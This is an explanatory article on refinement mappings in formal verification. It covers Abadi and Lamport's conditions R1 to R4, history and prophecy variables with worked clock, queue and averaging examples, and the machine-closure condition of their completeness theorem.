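# Refinement Mappings, History and Prophecy Variables, and When an Abstraction Map Must Exist

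## What is a refinement mapping, and what does it prove?

A refinement mapping is a function that translates each state of a detailed description of a system into a state of a simpler description. If the function meets four conditions, it proves that the simpler description allows all of the detailed system's observable behavior. Refinement mappings are part of formal verification, the use of mathematical proof to show that programs and circuits are correct. They matter most for concurrent systems, in which several processes run at once, because the processes' operations can interleave in too many orders to check one by one.

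The standard reference is *The Existence of Refinement Mappings* by Abadi and Lamport, a 1988 research report from the Digital Equipment Corporation. In a review at the front of the report, Jim Saxe illustrates the problem with a customer who orders a box with a certain circuit inside and certain wires coming out. The customer receives a brick of epoxy with the right wires but a different circuit. The manufacturer has met the order if the customer cannot detect the substitution without breaking the brick open. To be sure of this, the manufacturer must know that for every possible behavior of the circuit inside, at least one behavior of the ordered circuit produces the same signals on the wires.

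### States, behaviors and what an observer sees

A state machine consists of a set Σ of states, a set F of initial states, and a relation N that contains the pair ⟨s, t⟩ whenever state t may follow state s. Σ may be infinite, and a state may have several possible successors. A behavior is an infinite sequence of states that a system may pass through. If the system halts, the behavior repeats the last state forever.

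An observer sees only part of each state. For a first-in-first-out queue, the observer sees the numbers that go in and come out, which are the queue's external variables. Almost any usable description of a queue also mentions the list of numbers now waiting, which the observer can't see. That list is an internal variable, used only to describe how the state changes. In *Hiding, Refinement, and Auxiliary Variables*, Lamport (2019) asks the reader to try describing a queue in English without mentioning its contents, and reports that specifications written only in terms of the observable interface fail in practice even for simple systems. Specifications therefore keep their internal variables, but this doesn't imply that a real device contains them. A specification allows a sequence of visible states if some sequence of internal values could have accompanied it.

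A state machine determines which steps may happen but cannot require any step to happen. Abadi and Lamport therefore define a specification as a state machine plus a supplementary property L, which is a condition on whole behaviors. Usually the state machine expresses safety, the requirement that nothing bad happens, and L expresses liveness, the requirement that something good eventually happens. For the queue, safety means that numbers come out in the order they went in. Liveness means, among other things, that an attempt to remove a number eventually succeeds if the queue is not empty.

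### Steps in which nothing changes

These specifications must all permit steps that leave their variables unchanged. *Refinement in State-Based Formalisms* (Lamport, 1996) explains why, using a digital clock whose minute display is covered with tape so that only the hour shows. The obvious specification has one variable, hr, which starts at any value from 1 to 12 and advances by one at every step, with 1 following 12.

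With the tape removed, the minute display is visible. It changes sixty times an hour, and hr stays the same in fifty-nine of those steps. The first specification required a new hour at every step, so the clock violates it even though the hour display works as before. The specification is wrong because it doesn't allow anything else to change between one hour and the next, and an hour clock that also shows minutes or has an alarm should still count as an hour clock.

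The fix is to let every step either advance the hour or leave hr unchanged. A step that leaves all of a specification's variables unchanged is called a stuttering step. The specification of the hour-and-minute clock must also allow stuttering steps, since somebody may later add a seconds display. In general, if a specification allows a behavior, it must also allow every behavior that differs only by added or removed stuttering steps. The web page *Stuttering Steps* compares a specification to the set of all valid videos of a system. Increasing the camera's frame rate puts the same state on more frames, but the video is still valid for the same system.

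Because the specification allows stuttering, a clock that stops at four o'clock and stutters forever satisfies it. The supplementary property L rules this out for the clock by requiring that the display keep advancing. Lamport and Merz (2022), in *Prophecy Made Simple*, regard the possibility of halting as a feature, since safety and liveness require different proofs and are best kept separate.

A poor choice of external variables can also hide repeated operations. Suppose the visible record of a queue consists of the latest operation, and a user removes the number 7 twice in a row. The record is "get 7" both times, just as it would be after one removal and a stuttering step. Lamport distinguishes the two cases by adding to the record a marker that flips between 1 and −1 with each operation.

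### Implementation and the four conditions

Let S1 be the lower-level specification and S2 the higher-level one. S1 implements S2 when S2 allows every externally visible behavior that S1 allows. S1 need not allow everything S2 allows, so if S2 lets a device display any number, a device that always displays 7 implements it. The definition ignores internal state and internal actions (MIT lecture slides, 2020). It also assumes that the two specifications agree on what the observer sees. Abadi and Lamport give the example of a register that holds the integer −3 in S2 and the bits 1111100 in S1. They point out that we can't tell whether S1 implements S2 without a rule for reading bits as integers. A refinement mapping assumes that rule without proving anything about it.

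To prove the inclusion directly, we must start from an arbitrary behavior of S1, with visible parts e0, e1, e2, … and internal parts z0, z1, z2, …, and find internal values y0, y1, y2, … such that S2 allows the behavior (e0, y0), (e1, y1), (e2, y2), …. This is hard because each y may depend on the entire infinite behavior of S1, including states that come later. A refinement mapping is the special case in which each y depends only on the current state of S1, so that one function f gives (e, y) = f(e, z) at every point in the behavior.

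Write S1 as (Σ1, F1, N1, L1) and S2 as (Σ2, F2, N2, L2). A refinement mapping from S1 to S2 is a function f from Σ1 to Σ2 that satisfies four conditions:

- R1. For every state s of S1, f(s) has the same externally visible part as s.
- R2. If s is an initial state of S1, then f(s) is an initial state of S2.
- R3. If S1 can step from s to t, then either S2 can step from f(s) to f(t), or f(s) = f(t).
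- R4. If S1 allows a behavior, then applying f to each of its states yields a behavior that satisfies L2.

For example, let S1 be the hour-and-minute clock, with the minutes counted as internal, and let S2 be the hour clock. The mapping drops the minutes. Fifty-nine of every sixty steps leave the mapped state unchanged, which the second alternative of R3 allows, and the sixtieth advances the hour in both clocks.

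R1 and R2 concern single states and R3 concerns pairs of states, so a person or a program can check all three without considering a whole behavior. R4 is a liveness requirement, which does concern whole behaviors, but step-by-step reasoning is usually enough to prove it. For example, to prove that the hour keeps changing, it is enough to show that each tick of the minute display reduces the number of minutes left in the hour. That number cannot fall forever, so if the minutes keep ticking, the hour must eventually change.

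The four conditions imply that S1 implements S2. Suppose S1 allows some visible behavior. By definition, S1 has a complete behavior s0, s1, s2, …, including internal state, that produces it up to stuttering. Applying f to every state gives the sequence f(s0), f(s1), f(s2), …. By R2, f(s0) is an initial state of S2. By R3, each pair of consecutive states in the new sequence is either a step of S2 or a stuttering step, which S2 must allow, so the sequence is a run of S2's state machine. By R4, this run also satisfies L2, so S2 allows it. By R1, the new sequence has the same visible part as the original, so S2 allows the original visible behavior too.

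A refinement mapping from S1 to S2 proves only that every visible behavior of S1 is also a visible behavior of S2. Finding one is sufficient to show that S1 implements S2, but it is not necessary, because some correct implementations have no refinement mapping.

### A running average, from sequence to sum

Lamport and Merz illustrate the method with a system that receives integers one at a time and, after each, outputs the average of all those received so far. It has two external variables. The variable "in" holds either the latest integer or the special value "ready", which means the system is waiting for input, and "out" holds the latest average and starts at 0.

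S2 has two internal variables, num and sum, both initially 0. An input step changes "in" from "ready" to an integer and changes nothing else. An output step adds that integer to sum, adds 1 to num, sets "out" to sum divided by num, and returns "in" to "ready". S1 instead has one internal variable, seq, which holds the whole list of inputs. Its input step appends the new integer to seq. Its output step divides the sum of the list by its length and leaves seq unchanged.

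To prove that S1 implements S2, one has to compute num and sum from the state of S1. The natural guess is the length of seq and the total of its entries. It fails, because the two systems do their bookkeeping at different moments. When the first input, 3, arrives, seq becomes ⟨3⟩ immediately, and the guess gives num = 1 and sum = 3. In S2 an input step leaves both at 0, and they change only when the output appears. The mapping has to allow for the delay:

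- If "in" is "ready", num is the length of seq and sum is the total of its entries.
- If "in" is an integer, num and sum are the length and total of seq without its last entry.

With the inputs 3 and −2, the mapping gives these values:

| Step | in | out | seq in S1 | num in S2 | sum in S2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| start | ready | 0 | ⟨ ⟩ | 0 | 0 |
| input | 3 | 0 | ⟨3⟩ | 0 | 0 |
| output | ready | 3 | ⟨3⟩ | 1 | 3 |
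| input | −2 | 3 | ⟨3, −2⟩ | 1 | 3 |
| output | ready | 1/2 | ⟨3, −2⟩ | 2 | 1 |

Read without the seq column, the table is a behavior of S2. Read without the last two columns, it is a behavior of S1.

A single run can't prove the general case, so the conditions must hold for every state and step. R1 holds because the mapping leaves "in" and "out" unchanged. R2 holds because an empty list has length 0 and total 0. For an input step, the list without its new last entry is the old list, so num and sum do not change, as S2 requires. R4 holds trivially because there is no supplementary property here. The argument has a gap at the remaining step, the output step.

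The definition of an output step allows one from a state of S1 in which "in" is 42 and seq is ⟨3, 5⟩. The total is 8 and the length is 2, so "out" becomes 4. Under the mapping, num goes from 1 to 2 and sum goes from 3 to 8. But an output step of S2 adds the current input to sum, which would make sum 3 + 42 = 45 and the average 22.5. The translated step is therefore neither a step of S2 nor a stuttering step, so R3 fails.

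S1 can never get into such a state, because the latest input is always the last entry of the list. But this is a fact about the runs of S1 that does not appear in the definition of its individual steps, so it needs its own proof. A state is reachable if it occurs in some behavior that the specification allows, and a formula that is true in every reachable state is an invariant. The invariant for this example is that seq is a finite list of integers and that, whenever "in" holds an integer, seq is non-empty and ends with that integer.

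Proving an invariant takes an induction. It holds at the start, when "in" is "ready" and the list is empty. An input step preserves it, because the step puts the same integer into "in" and at the end of seq. An output step preserves it, because "in" goes back to "ready" and the second part no longer demands anything. With the invariant in hand the output step goes through. The total of seq equals the total without the last entry plus the last entry, and the last entry is the current input, so sum grows by exactly the amount S2 prescribes. The invariant also guarantees that S1 never divides by the length of an empty list. (In print, the invariant also requires "out" to be an integer, which the paper's own run breaks when it outputs 1/2. Reading "rational number" for "integer" repairs this and affects nothing else.)

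Conditions R1 to R4 don't mention invariants because Abadi and Lamport restrict Σ1 to states that satisfy whatever invariant the proof needs. Stating the invariant separately would take the same work. Finding it can take as much thought as finding the mapping, since it has to capture why the lower-level system's records stay consistent.

Every step of the averaging system corresponds to a real step of S2. More often, the lower-level system takes extra steps, as in a queue that Lamport builds from two shorter ones. New numbers join the back queue, users take numbers from the front queue, and an internal step sometimes moves one number from the head of the back queue to the end of the front queue. The mapping forms a single queue by appending the back queue to the front queue. If the front holds ⟨4⟩ and the back holds ⟨7, 9⟩, the single queue is ⟨4, 7, 9⟩. Moving the 7 changes the two parts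 to ⟨4, 7⟩ and ⟨9⟩ but leaves the single queue unchanged, so the mapping turns the move into a stuttering step. When the front queue is empty and the back queue is not, a user of S1 must wait even though S2 would allow a removal. This doesn't affect the safety proof, which only requires S1 to stay within what S2 allows.

### From abstraction functions to concurrent systems

The refinement mapping descends from the abstraction function in Hoare's *Proof of Correctness of Data Representations* (1972), which connects the data a program manipulates with the abstract objects its programmer has in mind. If a program keeps a set of numbers in an array, the abstraction function maps the array to the set of its entries. A routine for inserting a number is correct if running it and then applying the abstraction function gives the same set as applying the function first and then adding the number to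 the result. Hoare claimed little originality, calling the paper a "belated understanding and formalisation" of work by the people it cited.

An abstraction function suits a program that takes an input, produces an output and stops. But concurrent systems often run indefinitely, and their correctness depends on the order of everything they do. Lamport (2025) recounts in *A Science of Concurrent Programs* that around 1975 a few computer scientists began to extend existing proof methods to concurrent algorithms. At first they stated correctness as a list of properties that executions should have. Lamport came to see that one could instead state it as a more abstract program and prove that the algorithm implements that program.

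Lamport, writing later about the background to his paper with Abadi, says that refinement mappings were well established for such proofs by the mid-1980s. Simon Lam and Udaya Shankar based a method for verifying communication protocols on them in 1984, and Nancy Lynch and Mark Tuttle used them in 1987 to prove that one automaton implements another. Abadi and Lamport observe that none of this work addressed completeness, which is whether the method can succeed every time the implementation is correct.

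## Why can a correct implementation lack a refinement mapping, and what do auxiliary variables add?

A refinement mapping must compute the internal state of S2 from the current state of S1 alone. Abadi and Lamport give three reasons this can be impossible even when the implementation is correct. S2 may record history that S1 has discarded, make a choice before S1 does, or take more steps than S1 to do the same thing. In all three cases, they add a variable to S1 and leave S2 unchanged.

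### S2 keeps a record that S1 has discarded

Let S2 be a three-bit clock that repeatedly counts from 0 to 7 and may display as little as its lowest bit. Let S1 be a device with no internal state that displays 0, 1, 0, 1 and so on forever. S1 implements S2 because the clock's lowest bit alternates in the same way.

S1 has only two states, so a mapping would have to assign one clock value a to the display 0 and one clock value b to the display 1. The step from 0 to 1 then requires b = a + 1, and the step from 1 to 0 requires a = b + 1, where 0 follows 7. Together these give a = a + 2, which is false for every value on an eight-value clock. The mapping also can't turn the steps into stuttering steps, because R1 requires it to preserve the display, which changes at every step.

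A refinement mapping exists once we add to S1 a variable h that starts at 0 and increases by one at each step, returning to 0 after 7. The mapping takes the clock value from h. We call h a history variable because it records the number of steps S1 has taken, modulo 8, and never affects the display.

The same failure occurs in the averaging system if its two versions swap places, so that S1 stores only num and sum and S2 stores the whole list seq. S1 still implements S2, because both versions produce the same outputs. A run of S1 with inputs 3 and −2 ends in the same state as a run with inputs 0 and 1, with two inputs counted, a sum of 1 and an average of 1/2 on display. But R2 and R3 force the mapping to follow S2 step by step, so it would have to assign this one state both ⟨3, −2⟩ and ⟨0, 1⟩, which a function can't do. Lamport and Merz add a history variable h that starts as the empty list.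 Each input step appends the new number to h, each output step leaves h unchanged, and the mapping sets seq equal to h.

Lamport says the full list in this example is arguably the clearest way to explain what the output should be, but a bad way to describe how to build the system. Missing history is therefore common, since it occurs whenever people write the specification to be clear and the implementation to be efficient.

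### S2 settles a choice before S1 does

In Abadi and Lamport's second example, two systems display ten arbitrary values in sequence. In the version used here, the values are decimal digits, and the display also shows how many have appeared. S2 starts with a list of ten digits and displays them in order, removing each from the list. S1 has no list and can display any digit at each step. Either system can display any sequence of ten digits, so each implements the other.

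Dropping the list gives a refinement mapping from S2 to S1. A mapping from S1 to S2 would have to send the initial state of S1 to an initial state of S2, which contains one particular list. If that list begins with 4, S1 can still display 7, and S2 has no matching step from that state.

At the start nothing has happened yet, so a record of the past can't supply the later digits that the mapping needs. Abadi and Lamport therefore add a prophecy variable p, which in this example holds the digits still to come. It may start as any list of ten digits. A step of S1 may display only the first digit in p, and then removes it. The mapping sets the list in S2 equal to p. S1 can still display every sequence it could before, because for every sequence there is a starting value of p that allows it.

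### S2 takes more steps than S1

Let both systems be clocks that show hours and minutes and keep the seconds internal. Each step of S2 advances the time by one second, and each step of S1 advances it by ten seconds. An observer sees the same hours and minutes from both, because the number of stuttering steps between two changes doesn't matter.

S2 implements S1, and the mapping that proves it rounds the time down to a multiple of ten seconds, so nine of every ten steps of S2 become stuttering steps. No mapping works in the reverse direction. S1 can change the minute display every six steps, and a mapping turns each step into a single step or a stuttering step, so the mapped behavior would also change the display every six steps. But S2 requires fifty-nine internal steps between display changes. R3 lets a mapping turn extra steps of S1 into stuttering steps, but doesn't let it add steps that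 S1 doesn't take. To make a mapping possible, we must add steps to S1 in which only an auxiliary variable changes.

### What the added variable must leave alone

All three repairs use the same argument. Let S1ᵃ be S1 with an auxiliary variable a. If S1ᵃ has exactly the visible behaviors of S1, and a refinement mapping shows that S1ᵃ implements S2, then S1 implements S2. The first condition matters because the mapping would prove nothing about any visible behaviors of S1 that the new variable ruled out. If those behaviors violated S2, a faulty implementation could appear correct.

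Abadi and Lamport deal with this by listing conditions on the added variable and proving once, for all specifications, that the conditions are enough. *Auxiliary Variables in TLA+* (Lamport and Merz, 2017), a guide for engineers who use Lamport's specification language TLA+, describes auxiliary variables as ones that do not alter the actual variables and that nobody needs to implement. This matters for prophecy variables because a device that held the next ten digits of an unpredictable display would be hard to build. Merz and Lamport (2017) likewise state in their talk slides, *Revisiting Auxiliary Variables*, that such variables are for proofs and that a specification containing them need not be implementable.

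### History variables

Let S = (Σ, F, N, L) be the original specification, with its states, initial states, steps and supplementary property. Let Sʰ = (Σʰ, Fʰ, Nʰ, Lʰ) be the specification with a variable h added. A state of Sʰ is a pair (s, h). Write Π for the function that drops the added component, so that Π(s, h) = s, and write Π⁻¹(s) for the set of all pairs in the new state space that Π sends to s. Both extend to sets of states and to behaviors by working on one state at a time. Then h is a history variable if five conditions hold:

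- H1. A state of Sʰ consists of a state of S and a value of h. In symbols, Σʰ ⊆ Σ × V for some set V of values.
- H2. Dropping h from the initial states of Sʰ gives exactly the initial states of S: Π(Fʰ) = F.
- H3. Without h, every step of Sʰ is a step of S or a stuttering step: if ⟨(s, h), (s′, h′)⟩ ∈ Nʰ, then ⟨s, s′⟩ ∈ N or s = s′.
- H4. Whatever the present value of h, Sʰ can take every step that S can take: if ⟨s, s′⟩ ∈ N and (s, h) ∈ Σʰ, then there is an h′ with ⟨(s, h), (s′, h′)⟩ ∈ Nʰ.
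- H5. The supplementary property ignores h: Lʰ = Π⁻¹(L).

H3 prevents the new variable from creating behavior, and H4 prevents it from blocking behavior. Under H5, a person who adds h only has to change the state machine and can leave every liveness requirement unchanged. Abadi and Lamport say that this separation makes auxiliary variables practical.

The proof that Sʰ and S have the same visible behaviors has two halves. The first half starts with a behavior of Sʰ and drops h from every state. The result starts in an initial state of S (by H2), takes only steps of S or stuttering steps (by H3), and satisfies L (by H5), so it is a behavior of S with the same visible part.

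For the other half, take a behavior s0, s1, s2, … of S. H2 gives a value h0 that makes (s0, h0) an initial state of Sʰ. H4 then gives a value h1 that makes the move from (s0, h0) to (s1, h1) a step of Sʰ. The construction can always continue this way, because H4 applies to whatever value of h the previous move produced. Where the original behavior stutters, h can stay the same. H5 again gives the supplementary property.

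In practice nobody needs to check H1 to H5 separately. Lamport's book proves that the equivalence holds if h is defined by a formula for its initial value and, for each kind of step, a formula for its next value. The next-value formulas may use the old value of h and both the old and new values of all other variables. Since they always yield some next value, h can't block a step. Such variables go back at least to the 1970s, when they were sometimes called "ghost" variables. Abadi and Lamport cite Susan Owicki's 1975 thesis on proving parallel programs correct.

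H4 is also the reason no history variable can supply the missing refinement mapping in the ten-digit example. Suppose h starts as an arbitrary list of ten digits, meant to predict what the system will display. The mapping would send the initial state (s0, h0) to a state of S2 whose list begins with, say, 4. But by H4, the system must still be able to display 7 from (s0, h0), and S2 cannot match that step. The mapping needs a variable that restricts which steps can come next, and H4 does not allow a history variable to do this.

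### Prophecy variables

A prophecy variable satisfies almost the same conditions with time running backwards. Let Sᵖ = (Σᵖ, Fᵖ, Nᵖ, Lᵖ) be S with a variable p added, and let Π now drop p. In the simple version, which adds no extra steps, the conditions are:

- P1. A state of Sᵖ consists of a state of S and a value of p: Σᵖ ⊆ Σ × V for some set V of values.
- P2′. If s is an initial state of S, then every state (s, p) of Sᵖ is initial, and Sᵖ has no other initial states: Fᵖ = Π⁻¹(F).
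- P3. Without p, every step of Sᵖ is a step of S or a stuttering step: if ⟨(s, p), (s′, p′)⟩ ∈ Nᵖ, then ⟨s, s′⟩ ∈ N or s = s′.
- P4′. Whatever value p has after a step of S, some value before the step leads to it: if ⟨s, s′⟩ ∈ N and (s′, p′) ∈ Σᵖ, then there is a p with ⟨(s, p), (s′, p′)⟩ ∈ Nᵖ.
- P5. The supplementary property ignores p: Lᵖ = Π⁻¹(L).
- P6. Every state of S goes with at least one value of p and with only finitely many: for every s ∈ Σ, the set Π⁻¹(s) is finite and nonempty.

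P1, P3 and P5 repeat H1, H3 and H5. With a history variable, one knows the value before a step and must find a value after it. P4′ reverses this for a prophecy variable, so one knows the value after the step and must find a value before it. Merz and Lamport write the history case as h′ = f(h), which computes the new value from the old one, and the prophecy case as p = f(p′), which computes the old value from the new one.

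P2′ is stricter than H2 for the same reason. One assigns history values forward from the first state, so that state needs only one suitable value. Because one assigns prophecy values backward, the value at the first state depends on the choices already made for later states. Every value that can accompany an initial state must therefore be a valid starting value.

The ten-digit example meets these conditions. After k digits have appeared, p is a list of the 10 − k digits still to come. If a step displays the digit d and leaves the list p′, the list before the step was d followed by p′, as P4′ requires. Any list of ten digits may accompany the initial state, as P2′ requires. There are ten billion such lists, which is finite, so P6 holds. If the display could show any integer, there would be infinitely many lists and P6 would fail.

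### A counter that stops somewhere from 0 to 9

Abadi and Lamport illustrate the definition with a machine that generates a number from 0 to 9 by counting up to it. A state is a pair (i, b), where i is the visible number and b is an internal flag that is f while the counter runs and t once it has reached its final value. The machine starts in (0, f). From (i, f), it can move to (i + 1, f) if i is less than 9, or set the flag and move to (i, t), where it stays forever. Like any state machine here, it may also halt without setting the flag. The observer sees 0, 1, …, n, n, n, … for some n from 0 to 9, and the state does not determine n in advance.

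Now add a prophecy variable j, a natural number that bounds how many more times the counter will go up. The new specification has these parts:

- Its states are the triples (i, f, j) with i + j < 10 and the triples (i, t, 0).
- Its initial states are the triples (0, f, j), for every j from 0 to 9.
- Its steps go from (i − 1, f, j + 1) to (i, f, j), and from (i, f, 0) to (i, t, 0).

A run that starts with the prophecy 3 can go as follows:

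| Visible count | Flag | Prophecy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | f | 3 |
| 1 | f | 2 |
| 2 | f | 1 |
| 3 | f | 0 |
| 3 | t | 0 |

The original machine does not determine its stopping point until it stops. In the new machine, the initial value of j sets a limit on the count, but the count may stop below it. For example, a run that starts with j = 3 may halt at a count of 1, with j still equal to 2.

To check P4′, read the table from the bottom up. If the counter has just set its flag at i, then j is 0 afterwards and must have been 0 before. If the counter has just gone from i − 1 to i, and j is now some number with i + j < 10, then the earlier value was j + 1. The earlier triple is a proper state, because (i − 1) + (j + 1) is the same sum. P3 holds because deleting j from either kind of step leaves a step of the original counter. P6 holds because (i, f) goes with the 10 − i values from 0 to 9 − i,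 while (i, t) goes only with 0. (Abadi and Lamport's printed state space contains all natural numbers, and a state such as (12, f) would have no value of j at all. Restricting i to the numbers from 0 to 9 repairs this and changes no behavior.)

H4 fails, as expected, because the original counter can go from 6 to 7, but from (6, f, 0) the new one can only set its flag or halt. So a prophecy variable constrains individual runs, which a history variable never does. The visible behavior is preserved because the constraint differs from run to run. For each number at which the original counter might stop, some initial value of j lets the new counter reach it.

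Wrong prophecies do no harm either. Suppose the supplementary property required the count to reach 9. By P5 the new specification has the same requirement. Runs that start with j below 9 cannot meet it, so they are not behaviors of the new specification. The run that starts with j = 9 remains, and in it the observer can see everything that the original counter could show.

### Why only prophecy needs a finiteness condition

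Abadi and Lamport remove the upper limit by replacing 10 with ∞ in both definitions, so the counter may stop at any natural number or never stop. P1 to P5 still hold by the same reasoning, but P6 fails because each state (i, f) now goes with every natural number j. Adding the variable also changes the visible behavior. The original counter could run through 0, 1, 2, 3, … forever, but the new one starts with some natural number j and can go up at most j times.

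In effect, the variable has introduced a liveness requirement, that the count eventually stops, although the state machine contains no such condition. Lamport's book uses the same countdown to show what hiding a variable can do. A system starts with x = 0 and y equal to any natural number, and each step adds 1 to x and subtracts 1 from y as long as y is positive. These rules restrict only single steps, so they express a safety property. But when y is hidden, the visible property requires that x eventually stop changing, and no finite observation could reveal a violation of that requirement, so the visible property is no longer purely a safety property.

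The proof that prophecy variables are sound shows where finiteness matters. As with history variables, dropping p from a behavior of Sᵖ leaves a behavior of S. For the other direction, take a behavior s0, s1, s2, … of S and choose any n. P6 gives a value pn that goes with the state sn. P4′ gives a value pn−1 that leads to pn, then one pn−2 that leads to pn−1, and so on back to p0. P2′ ensures that (s0, p0) is an initial state. The first n + 1 states therefore have a consistent set of prophecies for every n.

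If the behavior halts, that completes the proof, because one can start from the final state, work back to the beginning, and let p keep its last value while the system stutters. A behavior that keeps changing has no final state to start from. The chain of prophecies built backward from the hundredth state may differ at every point from the chain built backward from the tenth, so the finite chains don't automatically join into an infinite one.

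Abadi and Lamport join these finite chains into an infinite one with König's lemma, which says that a tree with infinitely many nodes, each with only finitely many branches, contains an infinite path. The nodes at level i are the values of p that can accompany si, and the branches are the steps that Sᵖ allows. P6 makes each level finite. Chains of every length exist, but they start from only finitely many values of p0, so at least one value of p0 begins arbitrarily long chains. Only finitely many values of p1 can follow it, so at least one of those also continues arbitrarily far. Repeating the choice gives an infinite sequence p0, p1, p2, …, in which every move is a step of Sᵖ, and P5 ensures that the resulting behavior satisfies the supplementary property.

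With the unlimited counter, this choice fails at the first step. A prophecy that starts at j runs out after j increments, so it must start at n or more to cover the count from 0 to n. Every finite part of the endless run therefore has a suitable starting value, but no single value works for all of them. Abadi (2015) explains similarly that when a variable represents an internal decision on how long a system will run, the finiteness condition helps ensure that the system cannot run forever by undoing that decision infinitely often.

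History variables need no such condition because every behavior has a first state, and the record can be built from there one step at a time, however many values it might have had. In the conference version of their paper, Abadi and Lamport replace the three-bit clock with an unbounded one. The history variable that repairs the mapping must then count all the ticks so far, so infinitely many of its values can accompany the same displayed bit. This is harmless for a history variable, but a prophecy variable with the same range would violate P6.

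### Adding steps

The two clocks that count seconds need a variable that makes S1 take more steps. Abadi and Lamport obtain it by loosening two of the conditions on prophecy variables:

- P2. (a) Dropping p from an initial state of Sᵖ gives an initial state of S: Π(Fᵖ) ⊆ F. (b) If s is an initial state of S and (s, p) is a state of Sᵖ, then there are values p0, p1, …, pn = p such that (s, p0) ∈ Fᵖ and, for 0 ≤ i < n, ⟨(s, pi), (s, pi+1)⟩ ∈ Nᵖ.
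- P4. If ⟨s, s′⟩ ∈ N and (s′, p′) ∈ Σᵖ, then there are values p, p′0, …, p′n = p′ such that ⟨(s, p), (s′, p′0)⟩ ∈ Nᵖ and, for 0 ≤ i < n, ⟨(s′, p′i), (s′, p′i+1)⟩ ∈ Nᵖ.

Under P2, a state (s, p) with s initial need not be initial itself, as long as steps that change only p can reach it from an initial state. Under P4, one step of S may correspond to a real step followed by any finite number of steps that change only p. When there are no such p-only steps (n = 0), the two conditions reduce to P2′ and P4′. The soundness proof is nearly the same, except that a branch of the tree now represents a real step together with the steps added after it. The proof fills in those added steps after König's lemma gives the infinite path.

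For the clock that advances ten seconds at a time, let p run from 0 to 9. While p is below 9, each step adds one to p and leaves the clock unchanged. When p is 9, the clock advances by ten seconds and p returns to 0. If S1 reads T seconds, the mapping sets S2's time to T + p. Each added step then advances S2 by one second, and so does each real step, which takes S2 from T + 9 to T + 10. The minute displays agree because T is a multiple of ten, so adding at most nine seconds never reaches the next minute.

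This variable predicts nothing, and it qualifies as a prophecy variable only because Abadi and Lamport wrote the conditions broadly enough to cover added steps as well. Lamport and Merz later added such steps with a separate kind of variable, the stuttering variable, which they found more convenient. Its value s is normally 0. To add four steps after an action, we have the action set s to 4. While s is positive, the only possible step lowers s by one and leaves every other variable unchanged. The system resumes its normal steps when s is 0 again.

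Their example is the hour clock, which implements an hour-and-minute clock whose minutes are internal. The hour clock changes the hour at every non-stuttering step, while the hour-and-minute clock takes 59 more steps each hour. A stuttering variable s adds these steps by going to 59 whenever the hour changes and then counting down to 0. The refinement mapping can then define the minute as 59 − s, which is 0 just after the hour changes and 59 when the next hour is due.

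Adding s is sound because hiding it leaves the original behavior with finitely many extra stuttering steps, which the original specification already allows. Lamport and Merz use a different stuttering variable for the unusual case where S1 halts while S2 must still take internal steps. This variable keeps changing forever, so S1 never runs out of steps to match those of S2.

### How prophecy variables came about

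In a later note on the paper by Abadi and Lamport, Lamport recalls that researchers knew in the mid-1980s that a refinement mapping might need history variables. Lam and Shankar had used them in essentially all their mappings. Then Jim Saxe found a simple example for which history variables weren't enough, and devised a more complicated kind of mapping to handle it. Lamport realized that the ordinary kind would work if one first added a prophecy variable, a new kind of variable that predicts the future rather than recording the past. According to Lamport, Nancy Lynch later rediscovered Saxe's rule and used it to eliminate prophecy variables.

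Lamport then remembered an example, a first-in-first-out queue, from a paper by Maurice Herlihy and Jeannette Wing on linearizability. Linearizability requires each operation on an object shared by several processes to appear to happen at a single moment between the operation's start and end. The queue's specification keeps the waiting items in one definite order. In the implementation, the steps taken so far may only partly determine the order in which items can leave. A refinement mapping must still put the items in a single order, and the right order may depend on what the processes do next. A prophecy variable can supply the order of removal in advance.

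The acknowledgements in the 1988 report give a slightly different order of events. According to them, the Herlihy–Wing queue was the first example the two authors saw where history variables were not enough, and a suggestion from Saxe led to prophecy variables.

Lamport suspected that history and prophecy variables were the only auxiliary variables anyone would need, and suggested that Abadi, who had recently joined the laboratory, try to prove it. Abadi did so within a few weeks, but the theorem needed hypotheses that Lamport had not expected.

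## When do history and prophecy variables guarantee a mapping?

The theorem assumes that S1 implements S2, that S1 is machine closed, and that S2 is internally continuous and has finite invisible nondeterminism. Then we can add a history variable to S1 to obtain S1ʰ, and a prophecy variable to S1ʰ to obtain S1ʰᵖ, such that there is a refinement mapping from S1ʰᵖ to S2. Abadi and Lamport call this a completeness theorem because, under its conditions, every correct implementation can be proved correct this way. They credit Bengt Jonsson and Eugene Stark with similar results for smaller classes of specifications.

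### Limits of behaviors

To state the conditions exactly, we need the idea of a limit. A behavior σ is a limit of a set P of behaviors if every finite beginning of σ is also the beginning of some behavior in P. For example, let P contain every behavior that counts up from 0 and then repeats its last number forever: 0, 0, 0, …; 0, 1, 1, 1, …; 0, 1, 2, 2, 2, …; and so on. The endless count 0, 1, 2, 3, … is not in P, but it is a limit of P because each of its finite beginnings also begins a count that stops later. The closure of P, written cl(P), is the set of all limits of P, which includes every behavior in P.

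Abadi and Lamport define a safety property as a set of behaviors that contains all its limits. This fits the informal idea that nothing bad happens. A bad event happens after finitely many steps, so a behavior that includes one has a beginning that no allowed behavior shares. The set of counts that stop is not a safety property, because it lacks the endless count, which is one of its limits.

For a specification S = (Σ, F, N, L), let M be the set of behaviors that its state machine can produce, including those that stutter or halt. Let P = M ∩ L be the set of behaviors that S allows. Let O be the set of visible behaviors we get by dropping the internal state from the behaviors in P and then adding or removing stuttering. S1 implements S2 exactly when O1 ⊆ O2. M is always a safety property, because a state machine restricts only the first state and individual steps.

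### Machine closure

A specification is machine closed if M = cl(P). The inclusion cl(P) ⊆ M always holds, since P lies inside M and M contains its own limits. The reverse inclusion requires that every finite run of the machine can be extended to a behavior that also satisfies L. For the hour clock, the requirement that the display keep advancing meets this condition, because the clock can continue advancing after any finite run. A requirement that the display never show 7 does not, because the machine can reach 7, and no continuation of that run satisfies the requirement.

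Without this condition, L could contain the entire specification. Let S2 be the hour clock with no supplementary property. Let the machine of S1 allow the display to jump from any hour to any other, and let L1 allow only behaviors in which the display advances one hour at a time. S1 and S2 allow the same behaviors, but the machine of S1 has a step from 3 to 9. R3 requires S2 to have a matching step, and S2 has none.

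Auxiliary variables can't repair this. H4 prevents a history variable from removing the step, and P4 and P6 ensure that at least one version of it remains when we add a prophecy variable. An invariant doesn't help either, since the clock does show both 3 and 9. Only L1 excludes the jump, and under H5 and P5 adding variables doesn't affect L1.

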